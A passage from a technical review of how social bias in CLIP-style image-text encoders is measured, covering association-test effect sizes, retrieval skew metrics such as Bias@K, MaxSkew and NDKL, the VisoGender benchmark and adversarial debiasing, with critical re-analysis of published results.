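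Because *d* is measured in standard deviations, a small gap can produce the same *d* as a large one. A gap of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.02 gives a *d* of 1, and so does a gap of 0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.002. In a zero-shot classifier, the larger gap would multiply the odds between two labels by about 7.4, and the smaller one by only 1.2. Kawin Ethayarajh, David Duvenaud and Graeme Hirst made a similar criticism of WEAT in 2019. Standardising does let researchers compare encoders whose similarities have different ranges, so it is best to report both *d* and the raw gap.

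### Choosing the words

The words chosen to represent an idea limit what an association test can find. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) points out that an expert in the United States may not think to test for caste, and so could miss an association between certain Indian surnames and low status. The paper generates the tests automatically from the embeddings. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) instead offers a broader list for CLIP, with 374 words covering ten types of bias.

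Ghate and colleagues replaced the word and picture sets from earlier studies with ones that people had rated for pleasantness. The variance of the effect sizes fell by a third in the text-only tests but by only 4.8% overall, from 0.62 to 0.59.

Some problems remain despite the ratings. The 25 pleasant words include "brotherhood", which also refers to men, and the pleasant pictures include babies, which could affect a test of age. Two of the 25 unpleasant pictures show Ku Klux Klan rallies. An encoder might place these near pictures of White or Black people because of their subject, regardless of what it has learned about pleasantness.

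There is some evidence that association tests track human judgements. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026), which extends the method to video, reports that its effect sizes correlated with people's pleasantness ratings across ten image categories. But *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) found that CLIP's text network placed "cheap" slightly above neutral words on a pleasantness scale and "expensive" below them. Most people would probably expect the reverse, so a scale that works for flowers and insects may not work for every word.

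### Occupations and gender across nine regions

Mandal and colleagues used their pictures of men and women from nine parts of the world to test whether CLIP's gender associations vary by region. They compared each picture with five occupations held mostly by men, such as "mechanic", and five held mostly by women, such as "midwife". They call the encoder ViT-L/32, but OpenAI released no version with that name, so it is unclear which one they used.

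For each region, the researchers added up the average similarities to all ten occupations, separately for men and women, and took the difference between the two totals. This difference was smaller in regions that rank higher for gender equality on the World Economic Forum's Global Gender Gap Index, with a correlation of −0.78. The researchers conclude that CLIP reflects the level of inequality in each region.

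However, adding the two kinds of occupation together removes the stereotype from the measure. If men matched "mechanic" better and women matched "midwife" better by the same amount, the totals would be equal. An association test subtracts instead:

$$C = (m_{\text{male jobs}} - m_{\text{female jobs}}) - (f_{\text{male jobs}} - f_{\text{female jobs}})$$

Here *m* and *f* are the summed similarities for pictures of men and women. The last column applies this formula to the published figures.

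| Region | Published gender difference | Stereotype contrast *C* |
|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| West Asia and North Africa | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Latin America | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Southeast Asia | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| East Asia | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| North America | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Western Europe | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Eastern Europe | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The contrast is positive everywhere, which supports the finding that CLIP links occupations with gender in the stereotypical direction in all nine regions. But North America now has the highest score, level with South Asia allowing for rounding. The published figures are therefore weak evidence that CLIP stereotypes people more in less equal regions.

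In the same study, "terrorist" matched pictures of women from Southeast Asia and from West Asia and North Africa most closely. For a picture of two women from the latter region, a heat map showed that the one wearing a hijab influenced the model most. This suggests that clothing contributes to the association, though one example can't show how much.

In a second study, *Multimodal Bias*, Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023) used CLIP ViT-B/32 to assign one of 100 occupations to each picture in a collection built the same way. CLIP labelled 43% of the pictures of women "beautician" or "housekeeper". The most common labels for men were "chief executive officer", "musician" and "hairdresser".

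The team then used WEAT to check whether the occupations CLIP had chosen for men were closer to words such as "he" and "father", and those chosen for women closer to "she" and "mother". This step measures only the text network. The paper gives the effect size as 1.47 in its table of results but 1.96 in its discussion, both of which are large. Occupations that the text network associated more strongly with men tended to have fewer women workers in the United States (a correlation of −0.78) and higher median salaries (0.68).

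### First impressions of faces

People judge a stranger's character from their face within moments. These impressions are often inaccurate, but they affect hiring and criminal sentencing. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) tested whether 43 CLIP models had learned the same impressions. They used 1,004 artificial faces, each of which at least 30 people had rated on 34 attributes.

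For each attribute, the researchers scored each face by the difference between its similarities to two opposite descriptions, such as "a photo of someone who is outgoing" and "a photo of someone who is shy". They then correlated these scores with the human ratings. A correlation of 1 means the model ranks the faces exactly as people do. The table shows averages for models trained on three sizes of LAION dataset.

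| Attribute | 80 million pairs | 407 million | 2.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Attractive | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Black | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| White | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

It is unsurprising that the models' judgments of happiness match people's, because a smile is visible. Since trustworthiness can't be seen, a model whose judgments of it match people's has learned a common impression, which may be wrong about the person. Only the models trained on the most data showed much of this match.

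The models also matched people more closely on attributes that people agreed about, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.76 across the three families of models. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that CLIP is more likely to learn a bias that is widely shared. However, part of the relationship may be a statistical artifact, because disagreement among raters makes their average noisier, which lowers its correlation with any other measure.

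The result for "White" fits the evidence that CLIP represents the word poorly as a description of people. For race, the researchers compared a description naming the group with "a photo of someone". Adding "White" produced scores almost unrelated to people's judgments of how White each face was.

These correlations show that CLIP's associations with faces resemble human impressions, but not whether CLIP associates one race or gender with more favourable traits, or which facial features produce the associations.

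### Changing one feature at a time

Hausladen and colleagues addressed both questions with CausalFace, a set of 18,000 matched pictures of artificial faces. The pictures were made from 100 starting faces and vary in race, gender, age, smile, lighting and pose. In ordinary photographs, one group may smile more than another, so researchers could mistake an effect of smiling for an effect of race. With CausalFace, they could change one feature and keep the others fixed.

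The trait words came from two psychological theories of how people judge others and covered eight dimensions, such as warmth and competence. Each score was the faces' similarity to a phrase such as "a photo of a friendly person" minus their similarity to "a photo of a person". This subtraction removes differences between groups in how well their faces match any description of a person.

Swapping one person's face for another of the same race and gender changed the scores more than altering the race or gender of a single face. Smiling affected the scores more than age did. As a face went from a frown to a smile, CLIP generally matched it better with positive words and less well with negative ones.

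Black women's scores depended unusually heavily on facial expression. They had the lowest competence score of any group with the strongest frown and the highest with the broadest smile. A test using only frowning faces and one using only smiling faces would therefore give opposite results for the same encoder.

Frowning Black women also had the lowest scores on seven of the eight dimensions, including one of negative traits such as dishonesty. CLIP therefore seems to match these faces poorly with trait words in general, good or bad, rather than simply associating them with bad qualities.

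Competence scores fell with age for White women and more steeply for Black women, but stayed roughly level for men. The patterns for Black women did not appear in FairFace or UTKFace, where the six groups also overlapped much more. Hausladen and colleagues argue that uncontrolled differences in expression, lighting and pose hide the bias in ordinary photographs. That means the effects are small compared with the normal variation between photographs, so a user searching a real collection might not notice them.

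The controls were imperfect because the groups' pictures differed slightly in brightness, and the study covered only one version of CLIP. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, bring the approach closer to everyday images by altering only the face in real photographs.

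## Retrieval skew: who appears when the query names no group

Retrieval skew is the over- or under-representation of a group among the top results for a query that names no group, such as "a doctor". It comes from the same similarity scores as an association test, but a photo search shows only the highest-scoring pictures, and this cutoff magnifies small differences between groups.

Suppose a collection holds equal numbers of men and women, and the men's pictures match a query better by half a standard deviation on average, a medium effect in an association test. If the similarities in each group follow a bell curve, men make up 60% of the top half of the ranking and 80% of the top 1%. In a collection the size of FairFace's training set, they make up about 85% of the top 100. Skew scores are therefore comparable only if they cover the same number of top-ranked pictures, *K*, from collections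 of similar size.

### Counting men and women

Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, measured the skew by counting. If the top *K* pictures for a query *c* include $N_m$ pictures of men and $N_f$ of women, the query's score is

$$\Delta_K(c) = \frac{N_m - N_f}{N_m + N_f}$$

The score is 1 if all the pictures with a gender label show men, −1 if they all show women, and 0 if equal numbers show men and women or no picture has a gender label. Bias@K is the average score over all queries.

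The queries were captions from COCO and Flickr30K, another set of captioned photographs, with words such as "man" changed to "person". The team tested one of OpenAI's Vision Transformer versions of CLIP. In the smaller COCO test, they put the result at about 6.4 men and 3.6 women in every ten pictures, which gives

$$\frac{6.4 - 3.6}{10} = 0.28$$

The Bias@10 they report is slightly lower, at 0.265, which corresponds to 6.3 men in ten.

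| Pictures searched | CLIP, Bias@1 | CLIP, Bias@10 | SCAN, Bias@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 1,000 at a time | 0.090 | 0.265 | 0.251 |
| COCO, 5,000 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.248 |
| Flickr30K, 1,000 | 0.115 | 0.359 | 0.396 |

The team trained SCAN, an older search model, separately on each collection. It scored about the same as CLIP on each one, and both models scored highest on Flickr30K. These results fit Ali and colleagues' suspicion that much of the skew comes from the collections containing more pictures of men. But SCAN may also have learned the imbalance from its training pictures, so the comparison is inconclusive.

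The low Bias@1 scores can come from pictures with no gender label, so they don't show that the first result is fairer than the rest. A picture counts as male only if at least one of its five captions contains a masculine word and none contains a feminine one. Pictures of mixed groups, of people described in every caption only as "a skier", and of plates of food all count as neutral. If the first result is neutral, the query scores 0, as if men and women were balanced. With ten results, at least one is more likely to have a gender label. Queries that have nothing to do with people also pull the average towards zero.

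Ali and colleagues also object that opposite skews cancel out. If "technician" returns nine men and one woman, and "homemaker" returns one man and nine women, the scores are 0.8 and −0.8, and Bias@10 is 0.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues used Google's top 100 pictures for each of 100 occupations. Crowd workers had judged the gender of the people shown, so the labels did not depend on captions. For each occupation, the researchers compared how well the pictures of men and of women matched the occupation's name. They averaged the gaps regardless of direction, so gaps in opposite directions did not cancel out. The average gap in cosine similarity was 0.011, enough to triple the odds between two labels in a zero-shot classifier. "Telemarketer", "chemist" and "housekeeper" were among the occupations with large gaps.

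### Scores for more than two groups

For seven racial groups, a single difference is not enough. Most studies use a measure that Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, developed for LinkedIn, where recruiters search for job candidates. Let $p_a$ be group *a*'s share of the top *K* results and $q_a$ the share it ought to have. Then

$$\text{Skew}_a@K = \ln\frac{p_a}{q_a}, \qquad \text{MaxSkew}@K = \max_a\, \text{Skew}_a@K$$

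A skew of 0 means the group has its desired share. Because skew is a logarithm, a group with twice its desired share (0.69) and a group with half its desired share (−0.69) are equally far from zero. MaxSkew is the skew of the most over-represented group, and MinSkew is the skew of the most under-represented one.

Suppose a collection has seven groups of equal size, and 40 of the top 100 pictures show White people. Their desired share is one seventh, so MaxSkew is ln(0.40 × 7), or about 1.03. This tells us nothing about who is in the other 60 pictures. Normalised entropy does take them into account:

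$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{a} p_a \ln p_a$$

*n* is the number of groups, and a group with no pictures adds nothing to the sum. *H* is 1 when all groups have equal shares and 0 when all the pictures are of one group.

| The other 60 pictures | MaxSkew | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from each of the six other groups | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| 30 from each of two groups, none from the other four | 1.03 | 0.56 |

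In the second case, four groups are missing from the results, but MaxSkew is unchanged. MinSkew would fall to minus infinity because of the missing groups, so researchers have to adjust the formula before they can average its values.

Entropy doesn't show which group appears most, since 40 Black people in place of the 40 White people would give the same value. It also fixes equal shares as the ideal, whereas MaxSkew can be used with any $q_a$.

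MaxSkew scores for gender and race are hard to compare because the maximum depends on the number of groups. With two equal groups, the score can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, even if every picture shows a man. With seven equal groups, the limit is ln 7, or 1.95.

### Taking the order into account

None of these scores changes if the women among the top ten move from the first five places to the last five, although users pay most attention to the first results. Geyik and colleagues therefore also use a ranking measure, normalised discounted cumulative KL-divergence (NDKL). It compares the group shares with the desired ones after the first picture, after the first two, and so on:

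$$\text{NDKL} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}\sum_a p_a^{(i)}\ln\frac{p_a^{(i)}}{q_a}, \qquad Z = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

where $p_a^{(i)}$ is group *a*'s share of the first *i* pictures. The inner sum is the KL-divergence, which is 0 when the shares match and grows as they move apart. The logarithm in the outer sum gives the early positions more weight.

With equal desired shares, the order man, man, woman, woman has an NDKL of 0.45, and man, woman, man, woman has an NDKL of 0.28. Even the second list can't reach 0, because the first picture must show one gender or the other. NDKL also doesn't indicate which gender ranks higher, so two women followed by two men would also score 0.45.

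### 374 words and the faces they retrieve

*Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* presents So-B-IT, a list of 374 words that could do harm if an encoder ties them to one group. The abstract gives ten categories, but the printed list has nine: appearance, behaviour, education and wealth, criminal justice, healthcare, portrayal in media, politics, religion and occupation. The researchers started from word lists in earlier studies and asked GPT-3.5 for more, keeping about 40% of its suggestions.

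They put each word into a caption, such as "a photo of an ambitious person", and retrieved the 100 best matches from FairFace's training pictures. A face doesn't show whether someone is ambitious, so they expected the groups to appear equally often. They then averaged the normalised entropy over the words in each category, once for gender and once for race.

The tests covered four models: OpenAI's ViT-B/32; an OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 trained on LAION-2B, a set of about two billion image-text pairs; FaceCLIP, trained on the face pictures in LAION-400M; and DebiasCLIP, a version of CLIP altered to reduce gender bias. None belongs to the SigLIP family. Gender skew was greatest for occupations, and racial skew for religion, politics and education.

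OpenCLIP was the least skewed of the four by race and the most skewed by gender, while DebiasCLIP was the reverse. Calling one encoder less biased than another therefore makes little sense without specifying the attribute. The models differ in size, training data and method, so the comparison can't show which of these matters.

Some of the gender skew for occupations comes from the word list, which includes terms that name a gender, such as "actress", "waitress", "policeman" and "delivery man". Returning images of women for "actress" is a correct result.

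To find out which words are associated with each group, the researchers used an association score instead of the top 100. The score is the single-concept effect size, which compares one group's faces with everyone else's. The table shows the highest-scoring words in OpenCLIP for three of the categories.

| FairFace category | Criminal justice | Portrayal in media | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | psychopath (0.32) | sassy (0.52) | attorney (0.87) |
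| Black | felon (0.37) | ghetto (0.42) | porter (0.48) |
| Latino | gang-related (0.20) | immigrant (0.28) | counselor (0.25) |
| Middle Eastern | terrorist (1.05) | barbaric (0.32) | historian (0.44) |
| East Asian | abnormal (0.40) | oriental (1.14) | pianist (0.50) |

For Indian people, the paper names "fraud" and "tribal" without giving scores. It names no top word for Southeast Asian people.

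The scores matter more than the words, because every group has a top word even if the association is weak. The link between Latino people and "gang-related" is small by the usual convention. For Black people, the top word in politics was "populist", with a score of −0.07, so every political word on the list matched other people's faces better. The high score for "oriental" mostly reflects the word's old-fashioned use to mean East Asian. That explanation doesn't apply to "terrorist". Its effect is large, and CLIP retrieved mostly pictures of Middle Eastern men for it.

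OpenCLIP's top 100 results also contained few Black or Latino people for almost all of the behaviour words. The researchers worry that software built on the model would fail to describe these people with ordinary human qualities, good or bad.

Some skews are much clearer when race and gender are combined. More than half of the pictures OpenCLIP returned for "homemaker" showed Indian women. Indian women make up roughly one in 14 of the faces in FairFace, so their skew is at least ln(0.5 × 14), or 1.95. A score for gender alone could not exceed 0.69 and would not show that the women were mostly Indian. OpenCLIP returned mainly Indian men for "farmer" and White men for "CEO".

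### What share should each group have?

Every skew score depends on the desired share, and a different choice can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a search for "an engineer" returns 75 men and 25 women. The shares in this example are invented:

| Desired share of women | | Skew for women |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | −0.69 |
| Their share of all people in the collection | 40% | −0.47 |
| Their share of the engineers in the collection | 25% | 0 |
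| Their share of engineers in the workforce | 15% | +0.51 |

The same 100 pictures under-represent women by two of these standards, match the third and over-represent women by the fourth.

Ali and colleagues use equal shares when the purpose is to show variety, as with pictures for recruiting material. Matching each group's share of the whole collection is equivalent to the equal-rates condition, which suits attributes that a picture cannot reveal, such as cleverness. Ramos and colleagues use the collection's shares when they calculate MaxSkew for the top 1,000 FairFace pictures. The two standards nearly agree on FairFace because its groups are roughly equal in size, but they can differ widely on an ordinary photo collection.

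LinkedIn chose the equivalent of the third row. For each search, Geyik and colleagues set the desired share of women to their share of all the candidates who met the recruiter's criteria. If the results match that share, qualified men and women have the same chance of appearing, which is the equal-recall condition. Before LinkedIn began adjusting its rankings, only 33% of searches gave representative results by this standard. LinkedIn can apply the standard because members list their jobs and skills. A photo search would need labels showing which people are engineers, and most photo collections don't have them.

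Matching image results to the workforce share would avoid misleading people about who works in an occupation. Wang and colleagues cite a 2015 study which found that skewed image results affect people's perceptions of how many women work in an occupation. But the right share depends on the country and the year, and a search engine that reproduces today's proportions may help preserve them.

### VisoGender: the same pictures with a correct answer

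A test can avoid most of this dispute by controlling which images are in the collection. *VisoGender* (Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023) contains 690 photographs of people in 23 occupations, with equal numbers of men and women in each. Some show a worker alone with an object, such as a doctor with a stethoscope. The others show the worker with a second person, such as a patient. All the pictures for "doctor" show doctors, and half of those doctors are women, so the first three standards in the table above all give 50%.

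To keep the numbers equal, the team left out occupations for which they could not find enough pictures of each kind, such as a female plumber with a male client. The omitted occupations are likely to be among those with the strongest stereotypes, so the results may understate the skew.

In VisoGender's retrieval test, CLIP ViT-B/32 ranked the 20 two-person pictures for each occupation by similarity to a neutral caption, such as "the doctor and their patient". Bias@10 was 0.16, or about 5.8 men in the top ten. For comparison, VisoGender split the pictures at random 3,000 times and recalculated the scores.

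| | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Random splits |
|---|---|---|
| Bias@10 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| MaxSkew@10 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| NDKL | 0.19 | 0.17 |

CLIP's Bias@10 is more than three standard deviations above the random average, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Its MaxSkew of 0.18 should be compared with a chance baseline, because random results would score 0.15. Even a fair draw of ten pictures from ten men and ten women produces an exact five–five split only about a third of the time, and MaxSkew is positive for every other split. Bias@K averages out to zero for random results because it keeps the direction of each skew, which also means that opposite skews can cancel.

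The evidence for differences between occupations is weaker. CLIP's results leaned towards men in 15 of the 23 occupations, but the scores varied between occupations no more than they did in the random splits. The scores correlated only slightly, and not significantly, with the share of men in each US occupation. The evidence supports a modest overall lean towards men, but not a ranking of occupations by the size of that lean.

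The second test has a correct answer, so it doesn't require a desired share. CLIP matched a picture to one of two captions, such as "the doctor and his patient" and "the doctor and her patient". The pronoun refers to the worker and is correct if it matches the gender annotators perceived. The table shows accuracies calculated from the published averages and gaps.

| People in the picture | Correct when the worker is a man | Correct when the worker is a woman |
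|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | 85% | 99% |
| Two people of the same gender | 70% | 88% |
| A man and a woman | 19% | 54% |

CLIP does better for women in every row, although the retrieval test favoured men. The last row helps to explain why. When a man and a woman appeared together, CLIP chose "her" for 81% of the male workers and 54% of the female ones. It seems to detect that there is a woman in the picture without identifying which person is the worker, and it chooses "her" more often overall. Much of its apparent accuracy with women is therefore a bias towards the word "her", like the bias towards male labels that other researchers found for pictures of eyes.

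VisoGender also tested "their" as a third option. For workers shown alone, CLIP scored the "their" caption highest for about 13% of the men but only 1% of the women. This is limited evidence for a male default, and it suggests how the results of the two tests could be reconciled. CLIP may tie "her" strongly to women but match neutral wording slightly better to men, so neutral queries retrieve more men. This explanation is tentative because a caption can score highest for an image without that image ranking high in a search for the caption.

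The pronoun test has drawbacks too. A model can do well on it only by recognising gender from appearance, an ability the team would not want anyone to use for surveillance. The test also can't detect a model that identifies every female doctor correctly but ranks them all below the men in a search for "a doctor".

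## Whether different bias scores agree, and what debiased models reveal

The same encoder appeared to favour men in one of VisoGender's two tests and women in the other. Two properties that psychologists check in any test help explain such disagreements. A test is reliable if it gives much the same result when repeated with similar materials, and valid if it measures what researchers say it measures. A bias score can be reliable without being valid. For example, if most of the sports pictures in a collection show men, a score may come out the same every time but reflect how the encoder handles sport rather than gender.

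### Bias on a whole collection and on its parts

Ramos and colleagues tested whether a bias score holds up across different kinds of picture. They took 29 versions of CLIP that differ in design and amount of training, and measured how well each one matched PHASE pictures with their captions. Let $r_a$ be the recall for group *a*, meaning the share of its pictures whose own caption is among the five best matches. The score rescales the recalls of the *n* groups so that they add up to one, then calculates their KL-divergence from equal shares:

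$$p_a = \frac{r_a}{\sum_b r_b}, \qquad D = \sum_a p_a \ln\frac{p_a}{1/n}$$

If recall is 60% for men and 40% for women, *D* is 0.020. It is only 0.0005 for the gap Garcia and colleagues found on PHASE, 53.2% against 49.8%. *D* does not show which group has the higher recall. It also ignores the overall level of recall, since 6% and 4% give 0.020 too.

To find natural subsets of the collection, the team then ran a clustering algorithm on each model's picture embeddings and kept the sets of pictures that all 29 models had grouped together. Five sets contained at least 100 pictures. For each set, the team ranked the models by bias and compared this ranking with the one for the whole collection, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

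| Subset | Gender bias, correlation with whole collection | Skin-tone bias, correlation with whole collection |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked pictures | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Sports | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Music | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Walking | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Guitars | −0.12 | not available |

Only the correlations for watermarked pictures were statistically significant. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias on the whole collection had the highest bias on pictures with guitars, so someone choosing an encoder for a music website by its overall score could pick a bad one.

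Ramos and colleagues conclude that bias varies across a model's embedding space, but chance may account for part of the result. A subset of 100 pictures might contain only 35 pictures of women, and a recall based on 35 pictures has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. With 29 models, a measured correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.5. Repeating the comparison with random subsets of the same size would show how much disagreement comes from small samples alone. Either way, a ranking of encoders from one collection is weak evidence about their ranking on a particular kind of picture.

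### The language and wording of the prompt

Researchers can also keep the pictures the same and change the text. In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) tested three multilingual versions of CLIP on about 11,000 FairFace pictures, with prompts in ten languages. For each prompt they compared two groups' scores by dividing the larger by the smaller and subtracting one.

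For prompts about crime, the gender gap in M-CLIP was 0.07 in Xhosa, 0.14 in French, 0.87 in English and 1.27 in Turkish. The faces and the image network were the same for every language, so the differences must come from the text. An audit in English alone would not have predicted the results for users searching in the other languages.

The paper's explanations are less secure. Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that languages with grammatical gender magnify bias, but M-CLIP's gap in Turkish, which has no grammatical gender, was about nine times its gap in French, which has it. They also conclude that every multilingual model has more gender bias than its English-only counterpart, but their figures for NLLB-CLIP, another of the three, conflict. The text reports a gender gap of 2.58 for crime in English, while the language-by-language table lists 0.07 for gender and 2.58 for race. An AI model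 translated the prompts, and the team checked only a few, so some of the differences may come from the translations.

Rewording an English prompt can also change a bias score. In *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) measured gender bias with several sentence templates. The association test's effect size changed sign between templates, and also between FairFace and UTKFace. MaxSkew over the top 1,000 pictures and NDKL, which gives more weight to early positions in a ranking, were steadier, so the researchers dropped the association test. Steadiness is a good reason to prefer these two measures, but it doesn't show that they isolate gender.

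### Backgrounds, objects and pose

*Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) found that photographs contain clues to a person's gender beyond the person's appearance. A classifier trained on OpenImages scored 63.1% at predicting gender even when a black rectangle covered the person, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers trained on one dataset also worked on another, so the clues are not specific to a single dataset. They include the average colour of a picture and the person's pose.

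In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) separated some of these clues. They reduced each picture to one kind of information, such as a list of the objects in it, and trained a classifier to predict gender from that alone. Random guessing would again be right 50% of the time.

| Accuracy from one kind of information | COCO | FACET | PHASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects present | 76.3% | 70.6% | 81.3% |
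| Background | 60.9% | 62.1% | 66.3% |
| Colour | 56.3% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Lighting | 51.0% | 49.9% | 60.1% |

The team then altered one feature at a time and recalculated the bias scores. Blacking out a random 10% of the objects changed CLIP ViT-B/32's retrieval skew by an average of 16.6%. A skew of 0.20, for example, would become roughly 0.17 or 0.23. Hirota and colleagues report only the size of the change, so the figure doesn't show whether the original scores were too high or too low. A blacked-out object may also be the one the search was about, such as a nurse's stethoscope. The researchers recommend publishing this kind of sensitivity figure next to every bias score, because they doubt that anyone can build a collection free of such clues.

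In *Balancing the Picture*, Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023) made the problem more concrete with a search program that could not be biased by anyone's looks, because it never processed the pictures. It compared the words of a query with the words of each picture's captions, after the team replaced "man" and "woman" with "person". They ran it on COCO's 5,000 validation pictures, alongside CLIP ViT-B/32 and a program that returned pictures at random.

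| | Random order | Caption words only | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias@10, all pictures | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| MaxSkew@25, all pictures | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Bias@10, equal numbers of men and women | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| MaxSkew@25, equal numbers of men and women | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The random program has the worst Bias@10 in the full collection because COCO contains 1,275 pictures labelled male and 539 labelled female, an imbalance of 0.41. CLIP's score of 0.23 is lower, so a positive Bias@10 on COCO is not evidence that CLIP prefers men.

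CLIP and the word-matching program have nearly the same MaxSkew, even when the numbers of men and women are equal. The word-matching program's skew comes from the scenes. A search for "a person on a skateboard" returns skateboarders, who are mostly men in COCO, while kitchen scenes contain more women.

To find out whether CLIP's skew has the same source, Smith and colleagues made a synthetic contrast set. They used an image-editing model to produce male and female versions of each of 3,973 single-person COCO pictures, leaving everything outside the box around the person unchanged. An encoder unaffected by gender would rank the two versions of a picture next to each other. Any 25 results would then include 12 of one gender and 13 of the other, and MaxSkew would be about 0.04.

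| MaxSkew@25 | Original pictures | Edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| OpenCLIP, 400 million pairs | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| OpenCLIP, 2 billion pairs | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| CLIP-clip | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| DebiasCLIP | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The last two models are versions of CLIP altered to reduce gender bias. The five models' scores are closer together on the edited pairs, and Smith and colleagues conclude that most of the measured bias comes from scenes and backgrounds. Scenes do seem to explain much of the difference between models, but the figures don't show that they explain most of the bias, because CLIP's own score fell only from 0.27 to 0.23. A score of 0.23 is equivalent to about 16 pictures of one gender and nine of the other, and the backgrounds can't have produced that imbalance because every scene appears once with a man and once with a woman.

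The edits could have produced some of it. Clothing and hair changed along with the person, and the researchers warn that the editing model may exaggerate features such as pink clothes or beards. They also used CLIP to filter the edited pictures, keeping only those close to real pictures of the intended gender in CLIP's embedding space. This favours pictures whose gender CLIP encodes especially clearly. Editing only the face, as Chen and colleagues did, avoids changing the clothing.

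### Training a prompt to hide gender

Debiasing a model is another way to test bias scores. If several scores measure the same underlying bias, a change to the model that lowers one should lower the others.

Berg and colleagues debiased OpenAI's ViT-B/16 without changing either of its networks. Their method adds two extra vectors to the beginning of every text query, in the place where the first words would go, and adjusts those vectors by training:

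1. CLIP compares a face with ten phrases, such as "a photo of a smart person" and "a photo of a criminal person".
2. A small neural network called the adversary receives the ten similarity scores and tries to guess the person's gender.
3. Training adjusts the extra vectors to make the adversary's guesses worse, while the adversary trains to improve them.

If the adversary can do no better than chance, the ten scores contain little information about gender. A trivial way to achieve this is to give every phrase the same score, which would ruin the model. The researchers therefore added CLIP's original training objective, calculated on captioned pictures from Flickr30K. The extra vectors minimise

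$$-L_{\text{adversary}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{matching}}$$

where $L_{\text{adversary}}$ measures the adversary's errors, $L_{\text{matching}}$ measures how badly pictures match their captions, and $\lambda$ is 0.05.

On FairFace, the gender MaxSkew over the top 1,000 faces fell from 0.233 to 0.113, and NDKL fell from 0.104 to 0.036. With equal numbers of men and women in the collection, the drop in MaxSkew means the larger group's share of the results fell from about 63% to 56%. Chance alone would give a MaxSkew of about 0.02, so some skew remained. The share of Flickr30K searches with a correct picture in the top five rose from 85.9% to 88.5%, as expected, since the vectors had been trained on other Flickr30K pictures.

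Berg and colleagues also tested how far the effect spread, using a version of the model trained against the adversary alone. The figures after debiasing are calculated from the percentage changes they report.

| Measured on | MaxSkew@1000, before and after | NDKL, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace, gender | 0.233, 0.073 | 0.103, 0.022 |
| FairFace, race | 0.549, 0.332 | 0.209, 0.114 |
| UTKFace, gender | 0.034, 0.021 | 0.014, 0.016 |

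The two measures moved in opposite directions on UTKFace, although both are computed from the same rankings. The dataset had little skew to remove, so the disagreement is small in absolute terms.

Racial skew fell even though the training used only gender labels, but some of this improvement may come from damage to the model. This version became much worse at searching, and its score on Flickr30K dropped from 85.9% to 64.2%. A search that returns more or less random faces will have a low skew for every attribute. Measuring racial skew on the version that kept its accuracy would help to settle this.

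The team also repeated OpenAI's test with crime-related and non-human labels. Gender debiasing reduced the share of White faces with a crime-related label from 26.9% to 14.9%, and of Middle Eastern faces from 8.8% to 4.5%. The share with a non-human label rose slightly for both Black and White faces, from 0.2% to 0.8%. Before debiasing, only 3.0% of Black faces received a crime-related label. The much higher rate for White faces fits the explanation that "White" is a weak label in CLIP.

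### Debiased models on other tests

Other researchers' results for debiased models are less encouraging. In the So-B-IT comparison of four encoders, DebiasCLIP had the least gender skew but the most racial skew. This doesn't show that removing gender bias made racial bias worse, because the comparison did not include the same encoder before debiasing. Berg and colleagues compared the encoder before and after debiasing and found that racial skew fell.

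DebiasCLIP also had the highest gender skew of the five models that Smith and colleagues tested on COCO. Its debiasing used face photographs and a short list of adjectives, whereas COCO has whole scenes and queries about activities. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because DebiasCLIP is a ViT-B/16 and the others were ViT-B/32. Before any debiasing, ViT-B/16 had a gender skew of 0.233 on FairFace, compared with 0.185 for ViT-B/32.

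Ali and colleagues tested the debiased model that Berg's team released and found that it did not noticeably reduce gender disparities on Flickr30K. They suspect that its training put too much weight on preserving accuracy. A model described as debiased may therefore score as less biased on one dataset but not on others.

### Removing a gender direction with a formula

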